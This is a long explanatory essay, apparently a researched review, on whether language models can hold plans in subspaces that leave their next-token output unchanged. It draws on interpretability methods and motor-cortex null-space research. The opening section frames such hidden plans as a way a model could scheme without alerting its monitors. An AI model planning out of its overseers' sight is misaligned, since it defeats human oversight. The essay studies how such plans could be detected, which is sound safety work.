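# Can language models hold plans in subspaces invisible to their outputs?

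## What counts as a plan inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. To generate text, software picks one fragment, appends it and runs the network again. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. Their basic training task is to predict the next fragment, yet their output often stays coherent over whole pages, so researchers have asked whether a model also carries information about words it has not yet written. The answer matters to safety researchers because, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a model that plans without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor it.

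### From text to the next token

The fragments are called tokens, and they can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and splits text in its own way. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a teaching tool for non-experts.

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives the sizes of several models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, vectors of 5,120 numbers and 64 layers. Llama-3.1-70B has a slightly smaller vocabulary but longer vectors (8,192 numbers) and more layers (80).

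A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so that the vector at each token position is a running total. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call its values at a given layer and position activations. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the two additions that each layer makes. Leaving aside some rescaling, they are:

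middle vector = old vector + attention (this position and earlier ones)

new vector = middle vector + feed-forward network (middle vector)

The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, while attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads. Each head takes a weighted sum over the residual streams at the current position and all earlier ones, but never later ones, with weights that depend on what those streams contain.

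This one-way rule matters for planning because the activations at an early position stay the same as the text grows, and every later position can draw on them. Something the model computes at the word "Texas" can therefore influence a word several tokens later in two ways. It can change the tokens in between, which then become part of the input, or later positions can retrieve it directly by attending back to "Texas". A plan that doesn't affect the current output can reach later positions only through attention.

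After the last layer comes a matrix, the unembedding, which turns the residual stream into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

At each step, the model produces a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Decoding then either samples a token from this distribution or picks the most probable one. "The current output" means the whole distribution, not just the chosen token.

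### Four tools, and what each can establish

Nobody can look at 5,120 numbers and see what they represent, so evidence about plans comes through a handful of indirect methods.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent. Sion (2026) stresses in *Before the Choice* that a failure to detect something supports conclusions only about the particular instrument and the cases tested, not about the whole model.

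Activation patching tests which activations cause a model's output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the output. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If an activation from the Eiffel Tower run makes the Colosseum run answer "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference between the two runs.

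Probing and patching can suggest opposite conclusions about the same model. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3-8B the probes did well, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Llama-3-8B and every other model they patched switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The probes had found information that predicted the animal, but the activations at that token alone mostly didn't determine which animal the model wrote.

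The last qualification matters because patching one site at a time can miss effects that depend on several sites together, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves. In one idealized case, such patching cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of a class of possible interactions between two sites, and the share rises to 71.4% for five sites. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a positive result supports a claim about what the edit does on the tested prompts, but not a claim to have found the one mechanism responsible.

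Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tried to change an answer from "eye" to "heart" this way. They took the mean activation over questions that suggest "heart" and subtracted the mean over questions that suggest "eye". They then scaled the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single token in a single layer. If the answers change, the vector has a causal effect on them, but it is harder to tell whether the model relies on that direction without steering.

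A direction that predicts a model's output well may still steer the model poorly. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next in a story. The probes scored higher on Google's Gemma than on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Yet adding a probe's direction to the activations changed the mix of events as intended in OLMo's stories but not in Gemma's, at least under the settings they tried.

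Transcoder features give a more detailed view but take more work to obtain. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to reproduce the output of one feed-forward network, with only a few of its many units active on any given input. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders with 163,840 units per layer for Qwen-3. Because each unit, or feature, is inactive on most inputs, people can often label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. Researchers can then calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers other features and the logits, draw the result as a circuit, and check it by switching features off.

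The circuit is an approximation. A transcoder never reproduces the original network perfectly, and the leftover error appears in the circuit as an unexplained term. The calculation also holds the attention weights fixed, so it tracks the information attention moves between positions but misses any feature whose effect is to change those weights. Joshi and colleagues add that a set of sparse features is one workable description of the activations and may not be the only one.

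### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen count information about a later word as a plan only if it meets two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which the model has an internal representation of a token or concept that causes it to output that token or concept at a position after the next one. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to output a context that "licenses" the planned word, meaning words that prepare a place for it.

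Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin." By the time a model has processed "Texas", it may already hold a representation of Austin. If removing this representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, that counts as forward planning. For backward planning, the representation would also have to help produce "is". It probably does not, since one can predict "is" without knowing the capital of Texas.

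Hanna and Ameisen reserve the term "latent planning" for cases that meet both conditions, so the Austin case does not qualify. It is still a natural place to start looking for hidden plans, because the model uses the representation later but apparently not at the current step.

Other researchers define planning differently. Maar and colleagues use "forward planning" for the creation of representations that encode properties of later tokens, and count it as successful if those representations causally affect those tokens. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, are much stricter. They require that suppressing a feature change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the planned word, and remove the planned word from the text. This definition excludes any plan that has no effect on the next token. Their search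 begins by isolating the features that explain the next-token prediction, so it would probably discard such a plan before testing it. When this method finds no planning, it therefore provides evidence against plans that are already shaping the text, but little evidence about plans that have yet to affect it.

Backward planning changes the words that lead up to the target, so it must eventually affect the output. The effect could be delayed, because a representation of the target could leave several tokens unchanged and influence only the later words that have to set up the ending.

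### Three senses of "invisible"

Ma and Rui ask whether models form representations of future outputs that are "entirely invisible to behavioral evaluation". The strength of this claim depends on what "invisible" means.

In the weakest sense, a plan is invisible if it is absent from the text written so far. Any internal plan is invisible in this sense until the model starts to act on it.

In a stronger sense, a plan is invisible if removing it would barely change the probability of any possible next token. Even an observer who could see every probability, not only the sampled token, would find no sign of the plan at that step.

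The remaining sense depends on where the plan is located. The unembedding responds strongly to some directions in the residual stream and hardly at all to others, and a plan could lie in the latter. The logit lens, a common technique that applies the unembedding to intermediate layers to see which tokens they favor, would miss such a plan. Lincroft and colleagues warn that information a model relies on may not appear among the lens's top-ranked tokens.

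A middle-layer vector that the unembedding would ignore can still change the current output if later layers convert it into something the unembedding does read. Later layers can also cancel a vector that the unembedding would have read clearly. An experimenter who wants to show that a plan is both absent from the output distribution and located in weakly read directions therefore has to measure both.

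In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task, a model's plan does not appear in the text but does affect its output probabilities. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". The prompt doesn't name the profession, but in the 14-billion-parameter model, features that represent "accountant" are already active at the word "is", and they feed into features that promote "an" over "a". Where the correct article was "an", setting such planning features to zero lowered its probability. In cases that a model had got wrong, multiplying them by five raised the correct article's probability, while boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Someone watching the probabilities would see "an" rise and could infer that the word after it starts with a vowel sound.

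One objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, so "an" is just the first piece of that word and involves no plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that they find similar features when a model must choose between "is" and "are" in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where this explanation is much less plausible. Maar and colleagues saw the same kind of effect on articles. In all 23 models they tested, steering the planned answer toward a noun such as "heart" or "eye" shifted the choice between "a" and "an" before the noun appeared.

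On prompts that call for "a", by contrast, switching off the planning features barely changed the probability of the article, though roughly as many were active as on the "an" prompts. Perhaps "a" is such a strong default that a representation of, say, "therapist" doesn't affect the output until the noun is due. If so, it could be a plan that the current output does not reveal. But Hanna and Ameisen measured the effect on the article, which doesn't show whether removing the features would also have changed the noun.

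Motor cortex can do something like this when it prepares a movement while the muscles stay still. In language models, plans that don't appear in the text are well documented. We don't yet know whether any plan is invisible in a stronger sense, either because it causes a later word while leaving the current next-token distribution nearly unchanged, or because it lies in directions that the unembedding barely reads.

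## How does motor cortex prepare a movement without making it?

Many of the neurons that help drive the muscles change their firing rates well before muscle activity changes. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, trained two monkeys on a task that neuroscientists often use to study movement preparation. Each monkey touched the center of a screen, saw a target appear in one of eight places around it, and had to wait up to a second for a go cue before reaching. During the wait, neurons in primary motor cortex and the adjacent dorsal premotor cortex fired at rates that depended on where the target was, while the hand stayed still and the activity of the arm muscles hardly changed.

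This early activity seems to help the animal make the movement. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* (Lara, Elsayed and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier findings that the activity predicts how fast an animal will react to the go cue. Animals usually react faster if they have had time to prepare, and disrupting the activity removes that advantage. The puzzle is why activity in cells so closely tied to movement doesn't move the arm at once.

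### Weak signals and closed gates

Elsayed and colleagues found that a neuron usually fired most for one target during preparation and for a different target during movement. This is evidence against a long-standing explanation that preparation is a weaker version of the movement signal, which activates the muscles only when it crosses a threshold. If that were true, a neuron that fires most before reaches to the right should also fire most during them.

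Another explanation is that a gate of inhibitory neurons blocks the signal until it is time to move. Rapid eye movements work this way. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, describe how "omnipause" neurons in the brainstem hold the eyes in place by inhibiting the circuits that move them, and release those circuits when they stop firing. There is less evidence of a gate for arm movements. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* (2013) reports no clear sign of such neurons in primary motor cortex, though they could be too rare or too small to show up in recordings.

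### Changes that cancel out

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, proposed that the arm needs no gate, because many changes in cortical activity have no effect on the muscles in the first place. They treated muscle activity as a weighted sum of neural activity:

m = Wn

Here n is a list of the neurons' firing rates, m is a list of muscle activities, and W is a table of weights that gives each neuron's effect on each muscle. The null space of W contains every change in n that leaves m unchanged. These changes are called output-null, and changes that alter m are called output-potent.

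The smallest example has two neurons and one muscle, with m = n1 + n2. Suppose the muscle pulls the arm to the right and both neurons fire 20 times per second at rest.

| State | n1 | n2 | m = n1 + n2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Preparing to reach right | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Preparing to reach left | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Reaching right | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Reaching left | 10 | 10 | 20 |

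The muscle responds only to the sum of the two neurons' firing rates. During preparation the rates change by equal and opposite amounts, so the sum stays the same as at rest. The plan is in the difference between the rates, which is +20 for a reach to the right and −20 for a reach to the left.

The muscle doesn't register the difference between the two neurons' activity, so that difference can move the arm only if it is converted into a change in their sum. In a brain, the network's own dynamics do this, through the way activity at one moment shapes activity at the next. In the example, the go cue sets both neurons to 20 plus half the earlier difference, which gives the last two rows of the table. Churchland (2024), in *When preparation pays off*, compares preparatory activity to an object's initial position and velocity, which determine its path.

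The example also shows why single neurons can be misleading. Neuron 2 fires less than usual before a reach to the right and more than usual during it, so anyone who recorded only that neuron would see its preference reverse. Neuron 1 fires at the same rate before a reach to the right as during it.

Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018) note in *Constraints on neural redundancy* that millions of neurons in the motor areas influence around thirty muscles in the arm and hand. A linear readout with so many inputs and so few outputs must have a large null space, meaning that it ignores most of the ways in which its inputs can vary. Kaufman and colleagues made the stronger claim that preparatory activity stays mostly within this null space.

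Kaufman and colleagues tested this on monkeys that reached along straight and curved paths after a delay. According to Lebedev's (2017) commentary, also titled *Cortical activity in the null space*, they condensed the recordings into a few main patterns and used linear regression to find the W that best converted those patterns into muscle activity during movement. They then applied the same W to the neural activity during the delay. The predicted muscle activity was very small, and most of the variance in the neural activity lay in the null space. They got a similar result for the step from premotor to primary motor cortex, treating activity in primary motor cortex as the output. Because they fitted W only to the movement period, the fitting did not guarantee the near-zero output during the delay.

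### Orthogonal but linked

In Kaufman and colleagues' account, preparation shares directions with movement but avoids the few that reach the muscles. Elsayed and colleagues found a more thorough separation. They recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other, and used principal component analysis to find the ten directions along which activity varied most during preparation and the ten along which it varied most during movement. They then divided the preparatory variance that the movement directions captured by the amount that the preparatory directions captured. This index would be 1 if the two sets overlapped completely and 0 if they were orthogonal (at right angles). It was close to 0 in both monkeys, and lower than for sets of directions drawn at random from the space the neurons' activity occupied.

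Few neurons were strongly active only during preparation or only during movement, but which neurons responded similarly to each other changed almost entirely between the two stages. The similarity of two neurons' responses during preparation barely predicted their similarity a few hundred milliseconds later (R² of about 0.1, where 1 is perfect prediction). A decoder trained on movement may therefore find nothing during preparation even though the information is there.

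The preparatory pattern nonetheless predicted the movement pattern. Elsayed and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the state of the movement directions 100 milliseconds after the hand began to move, based on the state of the preparatory directions before the go cue. R² was 0.95 for one monkey and 0.97 for the other. I would not read these figures as proof that the preparatory state causes the movement state, because both depend on the target, and two separate codes for the same eight targets could also predict each other.

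This result implies the one Kaufman and colleagues reported, because activity at right angles to every movement direction is also at right angles to the output-potent directions, which drive the muscles. The reverse does not follow. Elsayed and colleagues simulated four existing models of motor cortex, and none separated preparation from movement this cleanly, even though preparation avoided the output-potent directions in three of them.

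Preparatory activity appears even when an animal doesn't have to wait, which suggests that waiting doesn't create it. Lara and colleagues ran trials in which the target shot away as soon as it appeared, and the monkeys had to catch it. They reacted in about 200 milliseconds, faster than when they had waited for a cue, yet activity still appeared in the preparatory directions a few tens of milliseconds before it appeared in the movement directions. In other trials, the monkeys chose when to move and earned more juice for waiting. Preparatory activity grew as the reach approached, whereas a signal that held the arm back should have faded.

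### Is the estimated readout the right one?

Lebedev's main objection is that older experiments seem to contradict the null-space account. Georgopoulos and colleagues had represented each neuron as an arrow, scaled the arrows by firing rate and added them up. The sum is also a linear readout, but it already pointed toward the coming movement during the delay. By that measure, some of the preparatory activity was output-potent.

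Lebedev suspects that where the monkeys looked affected the results. Kaufman's monkeys had to keep looking at the center of the screen during the delay, whereas Georgopoulos's were free to look at the target. Gaze and attention both affect firing in these areas, so they could have distorted either result. Lebedev suggests making the animals keep their gaze fixed throughout, even during the reach.

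Part of the conflict may come from the choice of output. Georgopoulos and colleagues read out the direction of movement and did not apply their method to muscle activity. A pattern of activity can indicate where the arm will move without activating a muscle, so the same pattern can be potent for one readout and null for another.

Lebedev also points out that regression weights don't show how neurons are connected to muscles. Neural and muscle activity may rise and fall together because something else drives both. In that case, W describes a correlation, and its null space may have little to do with which cortical activity the spinal cord doesn't respond to.

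Hennig and colleagues avoided this problem by building the readout themselves, so they knew which dimensions of neural activity affected the output without having to estimate them. They connected 85 to 94 recording channels in a monkey's motor cortex to a computer cursor, which the monkey learned to steer with its neural activity. Of the ten main dimensions of that activity, two set the cursor's velocity and eight had no effect on it.

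Activity in the eight null dimensions did not vary freely. Hennig and colleagues compared several predictions of how it would be distributed for each cursor movement. The best prediction had an error of 13.4% and assumed that null activity keeps the same relationship to potent activity that it had under an earlier cursor mapping. The better of two models in which null activity did not depend on the cursor's movement had an error of 23.8%. Because the data were limited, even a perfect model would have had an error of about 6.7%.

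Kao and Hennequin (2018) suggest in *Null Ain't Dull* that if other brain areas can use only limited energy to control motor cortex, they can push its activity further in some directions than in others, regardless of which directions drive the output. Counting null dimensions therefore probably overstates how much room there is for a plan.

Preparatory activity does not automatically stay in the null space. In *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin (2021) built a model of motor cortex with no penalty for moving early. Its preparatory activity ended up in the null space, but at first enough of it fell outside to make the simulated hand drift. Penalizing premature movement fixed this.

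### Eye movements work differently

The clearest counterexample comes from smooth pursuit, the slow eye movement that follows a moving object. Darlington and Lisberger recorded neurons in a part of the frontal cortex that helps control pursuit, where firing ramps up while the monkey is still staring at a stationary spot. Like Kaufman and colleagues, they fitted a linear readout to activity during movement and then applied it to activity during preparation. The readout predicted an eye speed of 2.9 degrees per second, roughly in the direction of the coming target, although the eye was not moving. The main directions of preparatory and pursuit activity were 65 degrees apart, so the two kinds of activity partly overlapped.

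Darlington and Lisberger propose that this area controls gain, meaning how strongly the eyes respond to motion that the monkey sees. Turning up the gain has no effect until there is motion to respond to, so the preparation doesn't show while the eyes are still. To test this, they moved the spot for 50 milliseconds at different points during the wait. The same small motion produced a larger eye movement when it came later in the wait, and also when the monkey had reason to expect a fast target.

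*Somatosensory input drives membrane potential dynamics in motor cortex* (2026), a mouse study, raises a different doubt. It proposes that some of the activity before a movement is feedback from muscles that have begun to tense before the limb visibly moves. This is compatible with a null space, but it means that a motionless limb is poor evidence that motor cortex's output to the muscles hasn't changed. Experimenters have to record muscle activity as well.

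### From reaching to speech

Researchers now apply the idea to much more than waiting for a cue. In *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models*, Schimel, Kao and Hennequin (2023) simulated networks that controlled an arm and could receive instructions before the reach, during it or both. They scored each strategy on speed, accuracy and the size of the instructions, with a penalty for moving too soon. Early instructions gave the best score. To use them, the network needed activity patterns that did not immediately move the arm but led to patterns that did. Churchland argues that preparation is therefore a special case of a strategy that the brain may also use to correct a movement, cancel it or string several together.

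Speech is the closest biological parallel to a model that writes one token after another. In *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, Abramovich Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026) recorded neural activity in two people whose speech ALS had impaired. The participants heard nonsense words with three consonants, such as "KahNahSH", waited, and then tried to say them. The researchers could decode all three consonants from premotor cortex before the attempt began.

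The plan mostly covered only the next word. When one participant prepared to say "clouds", "vanish" and "abruptly" in varying orders, decoders using activity from the most informative area scored 0.75 on the first word (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their scores of 0.55 and 0.48 on the second and third words were not reliably different from chance. The participants' impaired speech may have contributed, since it can lengthen the pauses between words. Other brain areas may encode plans that extend further ahead.

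Unlike in the reaching experiments, preparation and speech shared much of their code. In that same area, decoders trained while the participant was listening scored 0.74 during both preparation and speech. They would have failed if the subspaces were fully orthogonal. The overlap doesn't rule out the original null-space account, in which preparation can share directions with movement as long as it avoids the ones that reach the muscles. But it means that a search for plans in another system shouldn't assume the plans will be orthogonal to everything the system does later.

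### What a test requires

The reaching experiments suggest three conditions for showing that a system holds an output-null plan:

1. The experimenter knows the readout, so that it is clear which changes in activity should affect the output.
2. Changing the planned activity changes a later output.
3. The same change leaves the present output as it was.

None of these experiments meets all three. Kaufman and colleagues estimated the readout and found almost no output during the delay, but they inferred the link to the later movement from recordings. Disrupting preparatory activity shows that it affects the later movement, but not that the output-null part is responsible. Hennig and colleagues knew the readout exactly, but they studied how monkeys steer a cursor, not how they prepare to steer it. Language models should be easier to test because researchers can inspect every weight and edit any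 activation. However, the path from an activation to the output is rarely a single linear step like W.

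## Where could a transformer keep a plan without changing its next token?

A transformer has a readout like the W of the motor cortex experiments, but only at the very end. After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream and multiplies the result by the unembedding. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, sets out this step. If r is the residual vector after the last layer, then, leaving aside constant terms:

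u = r / scale(r)

logits = Wu

The scale measures the typical size of the entries of r. W is the unembedding, and here it also includes a learned weight for each coordinate. Some models, such as the Pythia family, subtract the mean of the entries before dividing by the scale.

Suppose u contains a plan as a vector v. If the scale stays fixed, removing the plan changes the logits by −Wv. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the output stays exactly the same only if Wv adds the same amount to every token's logit.

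### An almost empty null space

The unembedding has far more outputs than inputs, the opposite of the readout in motor cortex. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*). To be invisible, v would have to shift all 50,257 logits equally, but v has only 768 entries. With so many more conditions than unknowns, the only solution is normally v = 0.

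Normalization adds a few exceptions. Making r longer without changing its direction has no effect, because dividing by the scale undoes the change. In models that subtract the mean, adding the same number to every entry of r has no effect either. But a plan stored this second way would be useless, because these models also normalize the residual stream before each layer's attention, so attention couldn't carry the plan to later positions.

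The null space is much larger if only a few tokens count as the output. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) analyzes this case for questions with four possible answers. The four answer tokens span at most 4 dimensions, out of 2,047 to 4,095 in the models it covers, so almost every direction is null for the choice between them. A plan could easily leave a multiple-choice answer unchanged and still change the probabilities of other tokens.

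### The effective null space

Few directions in the residual stream have no effect on the logits, so researchers look for those with the least effect. Singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix finds a set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a singular value equal to how far the logits move when the residual stream moves one unit in that direction. Stolfo and colleagues define the effective null space as the span of the k directions with the smallest singular values.

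The effective null space has a natural cutoff in GPT-2 Small, because the gains drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th of the 768 directions. Stolfo and colleagues used k = 12 for this model and k = 40, about 1% of the dimensions, for Meta's LLaMA2 7B. Most of the models Xu examined have no such drop, so their effective null space has no clear boundary. In seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, the gains decline smoothly, and only the Qwen models have any that are close to zero (two in one and three in the other). The mean squared gain of the bottom 5% of directions was 31% to 41% of the average over all directions. By my calculation, a change in those directions moves the logits a little over half as far as a typical change of the same size.

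A vector in the effective null space can still affect the output through normalization. Suppose v is perpendicular to the rest of r and just as long. Adding it makes r about 1.41 times as long, so normalization shrinks every logit to 71% of what it was. A token that was 7.4 times as likely as another is then only 4.1 times as likely. A vector a tenth as long would shrink the logits by only half a percent, so a plan would have to be small compared with the rest of the stream to avoid this effect. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that adjust the model's confidence this way.

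Small changes to the logits can also have a large effect if they fall on likely tokens. Xu gives the example of "She poured the milk into the", where a model might be evenly split between "cup" and "glass". Raising the logit of "cup" by 1 and lowering that of "glass" by 1 changes the split from 50–50 to 88–12. The same change to two tokens that each had a one-in-a-million chance would make almost no difference. For small changes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability.

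The gains don't include these weights, so every token counts equally. In all ten models, changes within the bottom 5% of directions altered the prediction several times as much, on average, as random changes of the same length. A plan in the effective null space may therefore not be output-null, so experimenters have to measure its effect on the probabilities.

### Why the last vector cannot hold a plan

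Even a perfect null space at the end of the model would be a useless place for a plan, because no later position reads the residual stream after the last layer. Attention in each layer reads the streams as the previous layer left them. For a head at position i in layer l, Ferrando and colleagues write the term that position j contributes to the head's weighted sum as:

(attention weight from i to j) × (residual vector at j after layer l − 1) × W_OV

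The matrix W_OV determines what the head takes from position j, called the value, and where it puts the result in the stream at position i. The attention weights depend on how well a query computed from the vector at i matches a key computed from the vector at j. A plan at position j can therefore affect a later position through the key, by changing how much attention j receives, or through the value, by changing what the head copies.

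Attention carries information only from one layer to the next layer up. Only the generated token carries information from the top of the model back to the bottom. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, point out that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold at most about 17 bits. Anything in the final vector that doesn't affect the choice of token is lost once the model moves on, so a plan that exists only there has no effect unless it changes the current output.

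A usable plan has to be in the residual stream before the last layer's attention, and preferably well before. A head in the last layer could still read it from an earlier position, but only that layer's feed-forward network and the unembedding could then act on it. Evidence on where models keep such information fits this argument. *ParaScopes* (2025) found that signals about the upcoming paragraph in Llama 3.2 3B were concentrated at roughly 60–80% of the model's depth. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the last few layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly represent the token it is about to write.

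The unembedding's weak directions still matter because a plan that layer 20 of an 80-layer model adds to the residual stream is still there after layer 80 unless a later layer removes it. Later positions can read the plan from the middle layers. Whatever remains of it after layer 80 reaches the unembedding, and its direction helps determine whether the plan affects the current output.

Attention only carries information upward through the layers, which also limits how many times a model can revise a plan without writing anything down. If one position reads a plan and changes it, the new version is at least one layer higher than the old one, so an 80-layer model can make fewer than 80 revisions in a row. This limit doesn't apply to a plan that stays the same, because any later position can attend directly to the original.

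In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) tested models on following 100 random moves around a small grid, which requires constantly updating a location. A standard transformer reached 68% accuracy, while their Feedback Transformer reached 100%. The Feedback Transformer blends the vectors from all layers into a memory that every layer at later positions can read, so even the last layer could hold a usable plan.

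Some feedback designs wouldn't allow this. LIFT, a model built by Tirosh and colleagues, feeds back its next-token distribution, limited to the 1,024 most probable tokens. This gives later positions much more information than a single token could carry, but it can't transmit a plan that leaves the distribution unchanged.

### A definition with two derivatives

To decide whether a plan in a middle layer is output-null, one has to follow its effects through all the remaining layers. Let h be the residual vector at position t after layer l, and let v be a small change to h. The direction v could carry an output-null plan if it meets two conditions:

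1. (∂ logits at t / ∂h) v ≈ 0, apart from any shift that all the tokens share.
2. (∂ logits at t+k / ∂h) v is clearly different from 0 for some later position t+k, again apart from a shared shift.

Each derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian, that gives the effect of a small change in each entry of h on each logit. The first condition means the plan doesn't affect the current prediction, and the second means it affects a later one. Both assume the text stays fixed, so v can affect the prediction at t+k only through attention, not by changing the tokens in between. As the "cup" and "glass" example shows, it is safer to check the first condition on the probabilities than on the raw logits.

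Gurnee and colleagues calculated closely related quantities for a different purpose. Their "Jacobian lens" estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. They built it by differentiating the final residual vectors at position t and every later position with respect to h, then averaging the results over 1,000 prompts. They also tried a "self-only" version, which keeps only the effect at position t, and a "future-only" version, which keeps only the effects at later positions. After the unembedding converts these effects to logits, an output-null plan should have a small self-only effect and a large future-only effect.

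They used these versions to test how well the lens worked, not to search for output-null plans. An average over prompts could also mislead such a search. If a direction raises a token's logit in half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount in the others, its average effect is zero even though it changes the output every time.

The averaging matters because the null space depends on the input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the nonlinear parts of several models (the normalization, activation functions and attention weights) at the values they took on one input. Each model then became a set of matrices that reproduced its output with a relative error of about one in a million at full precision, but the matrices were different for every input sequence.

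In the feed-forward networks of many current models, each unit multiplies what it reads by a gate whose value depends on the input. A change in what the unit reads has little effect when the gate is nearly closed but passes through when the gate is open. A direction can therefore be output-null after one word and output-potent after the next, even though the model's weights stay the same.

Golden also found that a few directions accounted for most of the output on any one input. This suggests there may be plenty of room for changes that don't affect the next token, but it doesn't measure that room directly, because freezing the gates and attention weights removes any effect a change would have had by altering them. Golden's matrices also start at the token embeddings, not at the middle layers where a plan would probably be.

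Derivatives describe the effects of small changes, but removing a whole plan could be a large change. They also don't show that the model ever writes anything in the direction v. Researchers can use them to find candidates, but then have to remove each candidate from a real run and check whether the present and later outputs change.

### An example with three coordinates

A hypothetical model has two layers, no normalization, and a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no". Its residual stream has three coordinates, a, b and c, and the unembedding adds a and c to get the log-odds of "yes".

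At position t, the first layer writes a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0. At position t+2, all three coordinates start at zero. In the second layer, an attention head reads b + c from position t and adds the sum to a at position t+2. The derivatives of the log-odds with respect to (a, b, c) at position t are then (1, 0, 1) for the output at t and (0, 1, 1) for the output at t+2.

| Change at position t | "Yes" at t | "Yes" at t+2 |
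|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 50% |
| Raise a by 2 | 95% | 50% |
| Raise b by 2 | 73% | 88% |
| Raise c by 2 | 95% | 88% |
| Raise c by 2, lower a by 2 | 73% | 88% |
| Raise a and b by 2, lower c by 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Raise b by 2, but only in the last layer | 73% | 50% |

Coordinate a affects only the current output, b affects only the later one, and c affects both. A plan stored in b is output-null, meaning it leaves the current output unchanged. A plan stored in c is also output-null if a changes by the opposite amount, just as two neurons can change in opposite directions without moving the muscle. The null space is the plane of all changes that keep a + c constant, and checking each coordinate separately can't find it.

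A change in the null space isn't always useful. Raising a and b while lowering c leaves both outputs unchanged. Changing b in the last layer also has no effect, because the head has already read the old value.

The null space can also depend on the input. Suppose the second layer in the example has a feed-forward unit that adds b to a whenever the current token is a comma. The direction b is then output-null after ordinary words and output-potent after commas.

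With two tokens and three coordinates, this model must have an exact null space. A real model has far more tokens than coordinates, so a plan stored in its version of b would probably affect the output at least slightly.

### Three ways to leave the output unchanged

**Directions that later layers don't read.** A layer could put the plan in directions that the remaining layers and the unembedding ignore at that position, as with b. This is plausible because an attention head's matrices have low rank, so each head can read from and write to only a small subspace of the residual stream (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026). *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) applies singular value decomposition to individual heads and feed-forward networks, which can show the directions each one responds to. *Talking Heads* found that models write some features into low-rank subspaces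 that later layers read, forming channels between layers. A plan could use such a channel and have little effect on anything else. But *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found only weak signs that the heads within one layer read from separate subspaces.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained a small transformer that seems to work this way. At each position it received a random number x and a switch. It had to output x if the switch was off, or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions if the switch was on. Computing sin(10x) for the current x therefore doesn't help with the current output, but the result may be needed later.

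Probes found it in the residual stream after the first layer. It was still there after the second and last layer, in different directions from the sum the model needed for its answer, and only the unembedding removed it. This was easier than it would be in a language model, because the output was one number and the stream had 128 dimensions, so a linear readout had to ignore almost all of them.
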